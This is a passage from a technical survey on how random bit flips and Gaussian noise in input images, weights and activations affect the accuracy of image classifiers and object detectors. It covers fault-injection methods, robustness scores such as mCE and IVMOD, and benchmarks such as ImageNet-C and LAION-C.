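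Bires and colleagues also take the value into account, because flipping the same bit can be harmless for one activation and ruinous for another. Their method splits the values in each layer into intervals in which a given flip changes a number by a similar amount. It assigns more trials to intervals that are common or hard to predict, and then combines the results:

failure rate = Σ (share of values in the interval × failure rate in the interval)

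Bires and colleagues checked their method on activations in ResNet8, an image classifier small enough for them to test all 9.4 million flips in their set-up. Their method needed 34,934 flips and 28 minutes, while an established sampling method needed 740,354 flips and more than seven hours. Both came within the target margin of 1 point, and the new method was closer in the most failure-prone layers. The weighting in its formula explains much of that advantage. When they applied the same weighting to the older method's results on a larger network, the two sets of estimates matched.

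They did not test input faults, but the approach should suit normalised images, because each colour channel has only 256 possible values and a tester can therefore calculate the effect of every flip in advance.

### Scores for bit flips in classifiers

The silent data corruption rate is the share of runs in which the output changes without a crash or warning. It differs from the loss of accuracy. Suppose a network labels 9,000 of 10,000 clean pictures correctly, and flipping one bit in each picture changes 40 labels. Of these, 25 go from right to wrong, 5 from wrong to right and 10 from one wrong label to another. The silent data corruption rate is 0.4%, but accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, from 90% to 89.8%.

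Studies differ on which errors count as silent. Bires and colleagues count every changed label. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, count runs with an infinity or NaN separately, as detectable uncorrectable errors, because a program can detect them. This distinction can matter a lot for floating-point inputs, where flipping the top exponent bit often produces NaN.

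To show the effect of many flips, researchers plot accuracy against p. Robust test error is the share of wrong predictions with the flips in place, usually averaged over several random patterns of flips. Stutz and colleagues use it in their studies of low-voltage memory. The relative accuracy drop compares the loss with the starting point:

relative drop = (clean accuracy − damaged accuracy) / clean accuracy

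Relative drop is the accuracy lost divided by the original accuracy. A network that falls from 90% to 81% accuracy and one that falls from 60% to 54% both have a relative drop of 10%, although the first lost 9 points and the second lost 6. With ten equally common classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time, so the relative drop of a network that starts at 90% levels off at about 89%.

Two other scores each reduce the whole curve to one value of p. Qin, Sun and Vucinic (*Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*, 2017) define R(0.95) as the highest bit error rate at which a network keeps, on average, at least 95% of its clean accuracy. They flipped bits in weights stored as 16-bit integers and averaged the accuracy of 40 damaged copies at each rate. R(0.95) was about 1.2% for a network that reads handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and 0.002% for one that classifies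 small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

The 95% threshold is easy to understand, but a network can pass it while making many more mistakes. The digit network was right 99.6% of the time, so its accuracy could fall to 94.6% and still pass, with about 14 times as many mistakes. The score can also be unstable where the accuracy curve is flat. In one of Qin and colleagues' tests on film reviews, average accuracy stayed between 83.65% and 83.73% from p = 1.0% to p = 1.3%, just above the threshold of about 83.4%. Small random variation in accuracy there could move R(0.95) by several tenths of a percentage point.

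Emonds and colleagues use the midpoint noise level, the point at which accuracy is halfway between its clean value and random guessing. They swept p from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹, repeated each run five times, and fitted an S-shaped logistic curve:

accuracy = (a_max − a_min) / (1 + e^((x − μ)/s)) + a_min

Here x is the noise level, a_max is the accuracy with the least noise, a_min is the accuracy of random guessing, μ is the midpoint of the fall in accuracy, and s sets how gradual that fall is. For an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 32-bit activations, μ was 2.2 × 10⁻⁶.

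The midpoint μ is estimated from the whole curve, so one odd measurement affects it less than it affects R(0.95). But a classifier at its midpoint is already of little use, and μ does not measure how early the decline began. For example, two invented ten-class networks could both have a clean accuracy of about 90% and a midpoint of 10 flips per million bits. Accuracy would fall to 95% of its clean value at about 7.2 flips per million if s is 1 flip per million, but at about 4.4 if s is 2.

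These values of p are hard to interpret without the number format and the size of the data. At p = 0.01%, a 32 × 32 picture stored as 8-bit pixels has two or three flips, compared with about 120 in a 224 × 224 picture.

### Scores for object detection

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and gives each box a label and a confidence value. Its usual score is average precision. For each class, the calculation ranks the boxes in the test set by confidence and plots the share of boxes that are correct (precision) against the share of objects found (recall). The area under this curve is the class's score, and the final score is the average over classes.

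Qutub and colleagues found that average precision can greatly exaggerate or hide the effect of a fault. They flipped single bits in weights and activations, not in input images. For the detector YOLOv3 on street scenes, flips in weights cut average precision from 89.4% to 34.4%. In an example with the same network and data set, only 3.2% of 1,000 images had a changed result. The faults had filled a few images with high-confidence false boxes, which went to the top of the ranking. In Faster R-CNN, another detector, flips in activations changed average precision by less than 0.1%, although 0.7% of images lost over 30% of their correct detections.

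They therefore score whole pictures:

IVMOD_SDC = share of runs in which the number of false boxes or missed objects changes, with no infinity or NaN

IVMOD_DUE = share of runs that produce an infinity or NaN

IVMOD stands for Image-wise Vulnerability Metric for Object Detection. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the same class as an object and the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. The matching does not use confidence scores.

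The scores measure how often a fault changes the result but not how badly. Qutub and colleagues recommend reporting them with measures of severity, such as the number of extra boxes, the share of correct detections lost and the area that false boxes cover. Because the method compares only counts, it also misses a fault that removes one false box and adds another elsewhere. It also treats a flip that happens to correct a mistake as corruption.

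Qutub and colleagues excluded bit flips in input images because they consider them a form of noisy or adversarial input rather than a weakness of the model. Their scores compare only the detector's outputs with and without the fault, so they would still work for such flips.

### Noise sweeps and robustness curves

A noise sweep works much like a test over p, but varies σ instead. For each of a series of σ values, the tester adds Gaussian noise to the finished pictures as described earlier and runs the test set, ideally with several random draws of noise. The tester then plots accuracy against σ. The 95% threshold and the midpoint can also summarise this curve.

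With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 90%, the choice of images alone gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. Comparing two networks on the same noisy images reduces this uncertainty, because the easy and hard cases are the same for both.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure error instead of accuracy. For tasks that predict a number, they use the mean squared error. For classifiers, they use the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the correct answer and runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (certain and wrong). For each σ, they estimate by repeated random draws

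θ(σ) = the smallest θ for which P(error with noise ≤ θ) ≥ 95%

The error will therefore be no higher than θ in about 95% of noise draws. A network with a smaller θ is more robust. This measure accounts for bad draws, which an average can hide, and requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

Their robustness curve plots θ(σ) divided by the error on clean data, for σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Levene and Harris fit it with the Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve whose two halves can differ in shape:

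y = d + (a − d) × exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

The curve rises from about d to a. The parameter b sets how steeply it rises, and c is the σ at which it rises fastest. The "knee", the point of sharpest bend before c, marks the end of the slow early rise. Levene and Harris recommend the knee as the limit of acceptable noise for classifiers. For networks that predict a number, they recommend the σ at which the error reaches twice its value without noise.

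The fit was close on all five data sets. On 1,000 MNIST digits with noise on every pixel, θ reached twice the clean error at σ = 0.15 and 2.8 times at the knee, at σ = 0.19. With noise on a random quarter of the pixels, θ doubled at σ = 0.46 and the knee was at σ = 0.33. These figures are a weak guide to accuracy, because the Brier score can double when a network becomes less confident but still gives the right label. The clean error on MNIST was 0.0137, so 2.8 times that is only 0.038.

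Levene and Harris also rank the data sets by a robustness index, which compares the shapes of the curves after scaling them all to the same height. The curves are more informative than the ranking, because the scaling removes the size of the damage. A network that predicts cancer death rates ranked first, although its error doubled at σ = 0.055, earlier than for any other data set. A heart disease classifier ranked fourth, although its error had not quite doubled at σ = 1. The cancer data set also had only 31 entries, which Levene and Harris used for both training and testing.

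### ImageNet-C

Separate sweeps are hard to compare, since each study chooses its own pictures and noise levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a shared benchmark, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation pictures:

| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
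| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every picture. The table below lists the noise settings in the published code for full-size pictures. The third column gives the bit error rate in 8-bit pixels that would cause the same mean squared error as the Gaussian noise before clipping, calculated with the formula from the section on single-bit errors.

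| Severity | Gaussian σ | Matching bit error rate p | Share of values that impulse noise replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.9% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 4.3% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 9.6% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 20% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 43% | 27% |

The code adds less noise to smaller images. The copy in YAMLE, a machine-learning library, uses σ values of 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18 for images 64 pixels wide. A result at "severity 3" therefore needs to be reported with the image size.

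Impulse noise is the entry closest to flips of the most significant bit (bit 7). It replaces a value with 0 or 255, with equal probability, which changes it by 127.5 levels on average, almost as much as flipping bit 7 does. For evenly spread pixel values, replacing 3% of them adds almost the same mean squared error as flipping each bit with a probability of 3%. The main difference is that impulse noise always produces pure black or white values, which a flip of bit 7 rarely does.

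Even the mildest impulse noise in ImageNet-C is comparable to a bit error rate of 3%, three times the 1% that Stutz and colleagues considered for low-voltage memory, so a network that does badly on ImageNet-C might still cope with realistic flip rates.

Hendrycks and Dietterich score each corruption type relative to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E is the network's error rate and A is AlexNet's, the corruption error (CE) for one type is

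CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where the numbers stand for the five severities. The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average CE over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. The relative version subtracts the clean error first, so it measures how much a network gets worse:

relative CE = Σ (E_s − E_clean) / Σ (A_s − A_clean)

Relative mCE is the average of this over the 15 types. The following invented numbers, for one corruption type, show how the two scores can disagree:

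| Network | Clean error | Errors at severities 1 to 5 | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40% | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Network A | 20% | 35, 45, 60, 75, 85% | 75% | 100% |
| Network B | 35% | 45, 55, 65, 75, 80% | 80% | 72.5% |

Network A makes fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures, but network B loses less accuracy between clean and corrupted pictures. Similarly, ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted pictures (an mCE of 76.7%) but lost slightly more accuracy (a relative mCE of 105.0%).

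Hendrycks and Dietterich also made ImageNet-P, which tests whether predictions stay the same under very slight changes. Its "flip probability" counts changed predictions, not flipped bits. For noise, it is the share of slightly noisy copies that the network labels differently from the clean picture. A fault-injection test counts the same thing, so flip probability is easier than mCE to compare with a silent data corruption rate.

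Other researchers have since made similar benchmarks from MNIST and from data sets for object detection.

### Criticisms of noise benchmarks and the replies to them

The same σ can mean different amounts of noise. On a scale of 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 is 25.5 brightness levels, but if a tester adds it after normalisation with a divisor of 0.229, it is only 5.8 levels. Levene and Harris multiply σ by the standard deviation of each input feature, so a pixel that varies little between pictures gets almost no noise. If a study reports its scale, readers can convert the figures or at least see that they are not comparable.

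Clipping makes the noise weaker than its stated σ, especially at the top severities. For evenly spread pixel values, noise with σ = 0.38 has a typical error (root mean square) of only about 0.29 after clipping, while noise with σ = 0.08 hardly changes. A black pixel cannot get darker, so clipping removes half of its expected squared error, and very dark and very bright pictures therefore receive less noise than others. Clipping is still realistic, since stored pixels have the same limits.

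ImageNet-C then saves the noisy pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, which adds compression damage and blurs sharp errors into neighbouring pixels. The benchmark's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, state a strong preference for these files over noise that a program adds during the test, because every network then gets identical pictures. This is a good reason to use the files when comparing networks, but adding noise directly to the decoded picture is more accurate for measuring the effect of σ alone or of a flip in one pixel.

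Fischer and Alemi (2020) note in *CEB Improves Model Robustness* that studies have processed ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, and they took their AlexNet error rates from an earlier study. Small differences in mCE between papers may therefore come from the test rather than the networks. Fischer and Alemi also report the plain average error, which does not need a reference network.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors can change which of two networks scores better. Suppose AlexNet's error is 50% on one corruption type and 90% on another. Network X has errors of 30% and 60%, and network Y has 40% and 45%. X has the better mCE, 63.3% against 65%, but Y has the lower average error, 42.5% against 45%. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others, and they say that any baseline will do. Other baselines would also put the types on a similar scale,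 but they would weight the types differently and could change the ranking.

The effect of clean accuracy on the score is harder to avoid. A network that makes few mistakes on clean images tends to have a lower mCE, even if noise affects it as much as any other network. Relative mCE corrects for this but can favor inaccurate networks, because a network that guesses at random gets no worse under noise and so scores a perfect 0%. It is safest to report clean error, mCE and relative mCE together.

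Another complaint is that the 15 types are not 15 independent tests. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, trained one copy of a network on each corruption type and checked how much it helped with the others. If G(1→2) is the improvement on type 2 from training on type 1, the overlap between the two is

overlap = ½ × (G(1→2)/G(2→2) + G(2→1)/G(1→1))

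with negative results set to 0. A score of 1 means that training on either type helps as much as training on the other. Laugros and colleagues found strong overlap among the three noise types, and also among corruptions that damage texture, such as noise, blur and pixelation.

As a result, mCE gives more weight to some improvements than others. Four robustness training methods lowered the corruption error of ResNet-50 by 10 to 22 points on a group of noise, blur and pixelation corruptions, but by only 5 to 10 points on the other types. Three of the four did worse than the ordinary network when a border or a square of the picture was covered, two corruptions that did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. This matters for damaged files, because a picture missing its lower part after a decoding error looks more like a covered picture than a noisy one. For random pixel noise, the overlap is helpful,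 since a good result on one noise type suggests a good result on the others.

The overlap also weakens a rule of the benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers to say if they do, but they allow training on other distortions, including uniform noise. Since robustness to one noise type tends to carry over to others, training on uniform noise probably also improves a network's score on the Gaussian noise test.

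Training images collected from the web may already contain the kinds of corruption used in robustness tests. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, and easily found examples with noise, blur and compression damage like that in ImageNet-C. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect earlier training on these corruptions rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

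The replacement benchmark, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. It contains more than 130,000 pictures in 16 broad classes. LAION-C separates models better than other benchmarks of this kind: scores for nine models trained on LAION pictures had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on the others.

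The evidence that the new distortions are unfamiliar is less direct. Li and colleagues measured a larger statistical distance between LAION and LAION-C (about 70) than between LAION and ImageNet-C (about 40). Models also found LAION-C harder, but a test can be hard for reasons other than novelty. To check that the pictures still contained enough information, they trained one large model on the distortions, which raised its accuracy on mosaics from 45.2% to 80.6%. The best models also matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers.

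Training on noisy images makes a test misleading if its purpose is to measure how a network copes with unexpected damage, but it is a sensible precaution for someone who only needs a classifier that works with a noisy sensor. LAION-C does not help with building such a classifier, because none of its six distortions resembles Gaussian noise or bit flips.

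## How much accuracy random bit flips in the input cost

One random bit flip in an 8-bit image rarely changes a classifier's prediction. In a test on handwritten digits, it lowered accuracy by 0.03 percentage points on average. Many flips do much more harm. At a bit error rate of 0.1%, a classifier of small colour photographs made more than twice as many mistakes as on undamaged images. Both figures come from flips in the input itself, which few researchers have tested.

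### How the error from one pixel spreads or disappears

A single-bit fault damages one of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour picture. Suppose that a classifier had only one linear layer, which computes the score of class A as

s_A = w_A1 x₁ + w_A2 x₂ + … + w_An xₙ + b_A

and the score of class B in the same way. If a fault changes the input xᵢ by δ, the gap between the two scores changes by (w_Ai − w_Bi)δ. The label changes from A to B only if this closes the gap. For 8-bit pixels, δ has a limit: with a normalisation constant of 0.229, the worst flip changes an input by 2.19. If the two weights differ by 0.01 and the gap is 2 (invented numbers), that flip moves the gap by 0.022, about 1% of what a new label would take.

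With many flips, some widen the gap and others narrow it, so they partly cancel. For independent errors with standard deviation σ, the change in the gap has a standard deviation of

σ × √((w_A1 − w_B1)² + … + (w_An − w_Bn)²)

If all 150,528 weight differences have a size of 0.01, the square root of the sum of their squares is 3.9. Flips at p = 0.1% match a σ of 0.08 after normalisation, so the gap typically moves by 0.31, which is too little to change the label of a picture with a gap of 2. At p = 1% the gap typically moves by 0.98, and about 2% of such pictures would get the wrong label. This estimate ignores the small average shift that flips cause in dark and bright pictures. Since the noise enters the formula only through σ, many bit flips and Gaussian noise with the same mean squared error would do about the same harm to this classifier.

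The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels that move two pixels at a time. One damaged pixel value affects about 12 outputs of each filter, or about 780 of the layer's 802,816 outputs (0.1%). Later convolutions combine neighbouring values, so by the last layers nearly every activation depends at least slightly on the damaged pixel.

Other operations can shrink or remove the error. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero. If a damaged pixel raises a sum from −0.8 to −0.3, the output stays zero. If it raises the sum to 0.3, the error shrinks from 1.1 to 0.3. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window. In a window with the values 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, an error that raises 0.3 to 0.7 has no effect, and one that lowers 0.9 to 0.2 reduces the output only to 0.5. Average pooling divides an error in one value by the number of values in the window but never removes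 it.

Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from the activations and divide them by a standard deviation. When the network makes predictions, batch normalisation uses values stored from training, so an error in one activation is rescaled but doesn't affect the others. Group normalisation calculates these values from the current image, so a small error barely changes the other activations, but a huge one can erase the differences between them. If one of 10,000 values is enormous, it becomes about 100 after normalisation, and all the others become about −0.01, whatever they were before.

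ReLU and pooling never enlarge an error, but convolutions can, because their weights multiply it. If each of n layers enlarges an error by at most a factor L, the error at the output is at most Lⁿ times the error at the input. For L = 2 and 20 layers, that bound is about a million. The effect of a bit flip in an 8-bit input is therefore bounded, but in a deep network the bound is too loose to be useful, and random errors usually grow far less than it allows.

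A 32-bit floating-point input has no useful limit on the size of the error from a bit flip. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and multiplying by a weight of 0.1 still leaves 1.7 × 10³⁷. ReLU removes the error where the weight is negative and lets it through where the weight is positive. At the end of ResNet-50, average pooling over a 7 × 7 grid divides the error by only 49, so the damaged pixel almost entirely determines the class scores. Further multiplication can also turn the number into infinity and then NaN. However, most random flips hit other bits and cause much smaller errors.

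In a video system, how long a fault lasts also matters. At 30 frames per second, a new frame overwrites a soft error in an uncompressed frame buffer after about 33 milliseconds, so combining the predictions from several frames can hide the error. Combining predictions works less well for weak memory cells, which damage every frame in the same places.

### Single flips in pictures of digits

*Edge AI Trustworthiness* (2025), by researchers at the TIMA laboratory in Grenoble, reviews 16 earlier studies of faults in neural networks. Only one lists the input image as a target for injected faults. Another used a neutron beam, which could hit any data on the chip.

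The Grenoble researchers tested bit flips in the input of LeNet, a small digit classifier from 1998, using a version that stores weights and activations as 8-bit integers. Without faults, it correctly labelled 98.05% of the 10,000 MNIST test pictures. For each picture, they flipped 5,484 randomly chosen pixel bits, one at a time, and ran the network after each flip, for about 55 million runs in total.

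For a margin of 1 point at 99% confidence, the sampling formula requires 5,484 trials for an image of 8,192 bits, or 32 × 32 pixels. The test therefore covered about two thirds of all possible single-bit faults. MNIST digits measure 28 × 28 pixels, so some flips probably landed in a blank border.

| Label after one flip in the picture | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Correct, as before | 97.95% |
| Wrong, same label as before | 1.86% |
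| Wrong, different label from before | 0.02% |
| Wrong, but correct before | 0.10% |
| Correct, but wrong before | 0.07% |

Random bit flips in the input lowered accuracy to 98.02%. A flip changed the predicted label in 0.19% of runs, and flips that corrected a mistake offset about two thirds of those that caused one. These figures are averages over all eight bit positions. Even if every label change came from flipping the most significant bit, at most about 1.5% of flips of that bit changed the label.

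About 93% of the harmful flips turned a 0 into a 1. This is likely because a digit consists of a few bright strokes on a black background, so most of the stored bits are 0. Photographs would not have the same imbalance because they have a wider mix of brightness levels.

The result is precise for this network but hard to generalise, because MNIST is an easy task. However, one pixel value is a much smaller part of a 224 × 224 colour image than of an MNIST digit, so a single flip there should matter even less.

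### Bit error rates of 0.1% and 0.5%

Stutz and colleagues flipped many bits at once in the 8-bit pixel values of small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They made the flips just before each picture entered the network and left the weights intact. They drew 50 random patterns of flips for each of the first 1,000 test pictures and used the same patterns for every network. The networks had about 5.5 million weights.

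A CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits, so about 25 are flipped at p = 0.1% and about 123 at p = 0.5%. At the higher rate, about 4% of the colour values are wrong, and because each pixel has three, about 11% of the pixels contain an error. The two rates give the same mean squared error as Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.018 and 0.041.

| Training | Clean error | Error at p = 0.1% in inputs | Error at p = 0.5% in inputs |
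|---|---|---|---|
| No bit flips | 4.22% | 11.1% | 23.7% |
| Weights limited to a narrow range | 5.73% | 12.8% | 26.5% |
| Flips in weights (1%) | 4.64% | 11.3% | 22.4% |
| Flips in weights (1%) and inputs (0.1%) | 5.57% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Flips in weights (1%) and inputs (0.5%) | 5.39% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Flips in weights (1%), inputs (0.1%) and activations (0.1%) | 9.09% | 11.5% | 13.8% |

For the network in the first row, 25 flips per picture added 6.9 percentage points of error and 123 flips added 19.5. Its accuracy at p = 0.1% was 88.9%, below the 91.0% that would be 95% of its clean accuracy. The highest input error rate it could tolerate by that standard is therefore below 0.1%.

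Dividing the added error by the number of flips gives about 0.28 points per flip at the lower rate and 0.16 at the higher rate. Both are well above LeNet's 0.03 points, but neither measures the effect of a single flip, because the harm from several flips may not add up evenly.

Training a network to tolerate faults in its weights barely improved its robustness to faults in its inputs. Limiting the weights to a narrow range, which helps greatly against flipped weight bits, made the network slightly less accurate on images with flipped pixel bits. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of robustness may partly conflict.

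Training with bit flips in the input images reduced error at p = 0.5% from 23.7% to 9.1%, even though the training rate was only 0.1%. It also raised error on clean images by about 1.3 points, so this training makes sense only if flips are common. Adding flips in activations as well raised clean error to 9.09%, and at p = 0.1% the network did no better than one trained without any flips.

The test used only 1,000 pictures, so an error rate of 11% has a margin of error of about 2 points at 95% confidence. Using 50 patterns of flips doesn't reduce this margin because the pictures stay the same. The jump from 4.2% to 11.1% is too large for the margin to explain, but the smaller differences between rows are uncertain. All of these results come from one kind of network and one data set of very small pictures.

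### Why some pictures are more vulnerable

A flip changes the label when it closes the gap between the two highest scores, so pictures with a small gap should be the most vulnerable. The LeNet results support this. Pictures the network already mislabelled tend to have small gaps, and about 4.6% of single flips in them changed the label, compared with about 0.1% in correctly labelled pictures. This difference also explains why so many flips corrected a mistake, even though only 1.95% of the pictures were mislabelled.

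In *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* (2024), Xue, Liu and colleagues flipped random bits in both the input and the layers of two neural networks. They tested AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and the object detector YOLO on pictures for autonomous vehicles, and measured the accuracy loss for each picture. The loss ranged from almost nothing to a great deal, depending on the picture. These differences were larger for AlexNet than for YOLO and generally grew with the number of flips.

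Their main comparison mixed faults in inputs with faults in layers, so it does not show how much of the difference comes from damaged pixels. It does show that an average can mislead. A network that loses 1 point of accuracy overall may be barely affected on most pictures but unreliable on a few, possibly the difficult ones for which a correct answer matters most.

### Pictures damaged in transmission

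A bit flip in a compressed file can make the file unreadable, leaving the classifier with no picture. Vaisman and colleagues found that with JPEG, BPG, ILLM and StableCodec, more than 80% of files were unreadable at a bit error rate of around 1%. The program can detect an unreadable file and ask for another picture, which it can't do when the damage is silent.

*Semantic Communication Enabling Robust Edge Intelligence for Time-Critical IoT Applications* (Cavagna, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured classification accuracy on pictures damaged in transmission. In its scheme, a small device sends pictures to a server and has no time to send anything twice. As in JPEG, the device converts each block of 8 × 8 pixels into 64 frequency coefficients, the first of which sets the block's average level. It sends the most important coefficients first, and the server can rebuild a picture from whichever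 ones arrive. A bit flip therefore seems to affect only one coefficient, whereas in JPEG it can disturb everything that follows.

They tested ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNet-V2 on a set of photographs of five kinds of flower and on Caltech 256, a set of photographs in 256 classes. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy at a bit error rate of 10%. The "robust" version was also trained on pictures with randomly missing coefficients, but not on pictures with flipped bits.

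| Protected data | Flowers, ordinary | Flowers, robust | Caltech 256, ordinary | Caltech 256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 44.2% |
| Signs of the first coefficients | 50.2% | 78.3% | 17.5% | 51.6% |
| All bits of the first coefficients | 71.4% | 87.7% | 33.7% | 72.0% |

The first coefficients make up only about 4% of the data, but protecting them raised the ordinary network's accuracy by 24 points on flowers and 19 on Caltech 256. An error in one of them shifts the brightness or colour of 64 pixels together, while an error in a later coefficient adds a pattern that is usually fainter. Errors in the first coefficients look like large misplaced tiles and evidently reduce a classifier's accuracy more.

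A rate of 10% is far above what low-voltage memory or a working radio link would normally produce, so these are stress tests. Their results are also not directly comparable to those for p = 10% in plain pixels, because one damaged coefficient changes a whole block slightly, while one damaged pixel bit changes a single value, sometimes by a lot.

Cavagna and colleagues also tested lost data by dividing each picture into packets of 1,024 bytes, about 36 for a flower picture, and dropping up to five at random. Averaged over zero to five lost packets, the ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.3% accuracy on flowers and 52.0% on Caltech 256, and the robust version reached 89.7% and 74.0%. All the first coefficients of a flower picture fit into two packets. When five of 36 packets are lost, the chance of losing at least one of those two is about 26%, so the average combines many mildly damaged pictures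 with fewer badly damaged ones.

### Bit flips and Gaussian noise with equal variance

In the linear classifier described earlier, only the mean squared error mattered. Mubarik and colleagues compared bit flips with Gaussian noise in a deep network, the image generator SD3.5-Medium. They disturbed its intermediate values with different kinds of error of equal variance and generated 3,780 images in all. Bit flips lowered the images' PSNR by 28 to 40 dB more than Gaussian noise did, which corresponds to about 600 to 10,000 times as much mean squared error in the final image.

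This result is a poor guide to bit flips in input images, because it comes from flips in floating-point numbers inside the network, where changing one exponent bit can produce an enormous value. In an 8-bit pixel, a single flip changes the value by at most 128 levels, so the gap between flips and noise should be much smaller. The gap could even reverse at low bit error rates, because most filter positions then contain no flip, whereas noise reaches all of them. But isolated large errors are more likely to survive max pooling, since a value that a flip raises by half the full range is often the largest in its window.

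The input results of Stutz and colleagues combine all eight bit positions, so they don't show which ones caused the mistakes. The top two probably caused most of them, because they account for 94% of the mean squared error. If accuracy depended only on that error, protecting the two most significant bits of each pixel value would make a network as accurate at p = 0.5% as it would otherwise be at about 0.03%. A direct test would flip bits in one position at a time and compare the accuracy loss with that from Gaussian noise of equal variance on the same images.

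### Flips in weights and activations

The table shows how often one random bit flip changed a label in the Grenoble tests on LeNet, for flips in the inputs and in each other kind of data in the network. Biases are the constants that a layer adds to its sums.

| Data with one flipped bit | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |
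| Input picture | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.03 points |
| Activations | 0.18% | 0.08% | 0.10 points |
| Biases | 0.21% | 0.03% | 0.18 points |

In LeNet, a random bit flip in the input image reduced accuracy more than a random bit flip in the weights, but most of the weights are in one large layer that tolerates faults well. In the first layer, where each weight is used at every position in the image, a flipped weight bit lowered accuracy to 97.86%, compared with 98.02% for a flip in the image.

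LeNet also has far more weight bits (about 492,000) than input bits (8,192). The averages in the table give small layers too much influence. If we correct for this and assume every bit is equally likely to flip, faults in weights would turn roughly three times as many correct labels into wrong ones as faults in the picture during a single prediction. A damaged weight also affects later predictions, unlike a damaged picture.

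The comparison between weights, activations and inputs looks different at a fixed bit error rate p, as Stutz and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 show. In a network with moderately limited weights and a clean error of about 5%, flips at p = 0.1% in the weights raised the error to 5.4%, flips in the activations raised it to 7.4%, and flips in the input raised it to 10.8%. The weights received about 44,000 flips and the image about 25. In the network without limited weights, flips at p = 0.5% in the activations gave an error of 47.1%, compared with 23.7% for flips in the input. Which data is most vulnerable therefore depends on the bit error rate and the training, so a single ranking would be misleading.

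In networks with floating-point weights, single faults can be far worse. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) estimated that in 40 to 50% of a model's parameters, one flip could reduce accuracy by more than 10% of its clean value. The chance that a random flip does this much damage is lower, because it also has to hit the right bit. If each of these parameters has one dangerous bit out of 32, only about 1.2 to 1.6% of random flips would do so.

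*Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) reports that, in two small networks, the top exponent bit accounted for about 93% and 91% of the parameter sign and exponent flips that reduced accuracy by more than 10%. The same bit is the most dangerous in a floating-point input.

As the rate of bit flips in weights rises, accuracy typically stays level at first and then collapses. *FT-ClipAct* (2019) explains that at low rates, the flips usually miss the critical bits or the network masks them. At higher rates, some flips turn a 0 into a 1 in the top bits of weights that were close to zero, which produces very large activations. Accuracy can also stay level simply because no bits flipped. Ko and colleagues found that the accuracy of ResNet-50 with bfloat16 weights and activations was essentially unchanged up to a bit error rate of 10⁻⁹. Its 25 million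 weights contain about 400 million bits, so at that rate only 0.4 flips are expected across all the weights. Among 224 × 224 images in the same format, about one in 400 would contain a flip.

Activation faults show the same pattern by bit position. Mubarik and colleagues flipped one chosen bit in 1% of the float16 values at a point inside ViT-L/16, an image classifier with a clean accuracy of 80.2%. Flipping the lowest exponent bit had no visible effect, with accuracy at 80.3%, but flipping the second-lowest reduced accuracy to 76.3% and flipping the third-lowest reduced it to 73.4%. With 32-bit numbers, ResNet-50 lost at most 1 percentage point of accuracy when they flipped any one of the lowest 24 bits in every value under test.

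Most of these results come from software that flips bits directly, without modeling the chip. *MRFI* (2023) compared this approach with a detailed simulation of an accelerator, using flips in the activations of the classifier VGG-16. Accuracy fell similarly in both as the number of flips grew, with some differences due to how the chip moves and schedules data.

The way a program represents zero can also affect whether a flip is masked. In the LeNet code from the Grenoble study, the lowest output of the activation function was −128, where ReLU normally gives 0. Most of the common harmful flips in activations changed a stored −128 to another value. These changes occurred after the activation function, so the function could not remove them. Of the harmful flips in these activations, 56% were from 1 to 0, whereas many earlier studies had reported that flips from 0 to 1 do the most harm.

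## How Gaussian noise lowers accuracy as its variance grows

Researchers have measured the effect of Gaussian noise in input images far more often than the effect of flipped bits. As the variance of the noise grows, accuracy usually stays near its value on clean images at first, then falls steeply and levels off near that of random guessing. All the tests described here added noise to the images and left the weights unchanged.

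On the 0 to 1 scale, adding noise and then clipping gives each pixel value x a new value:

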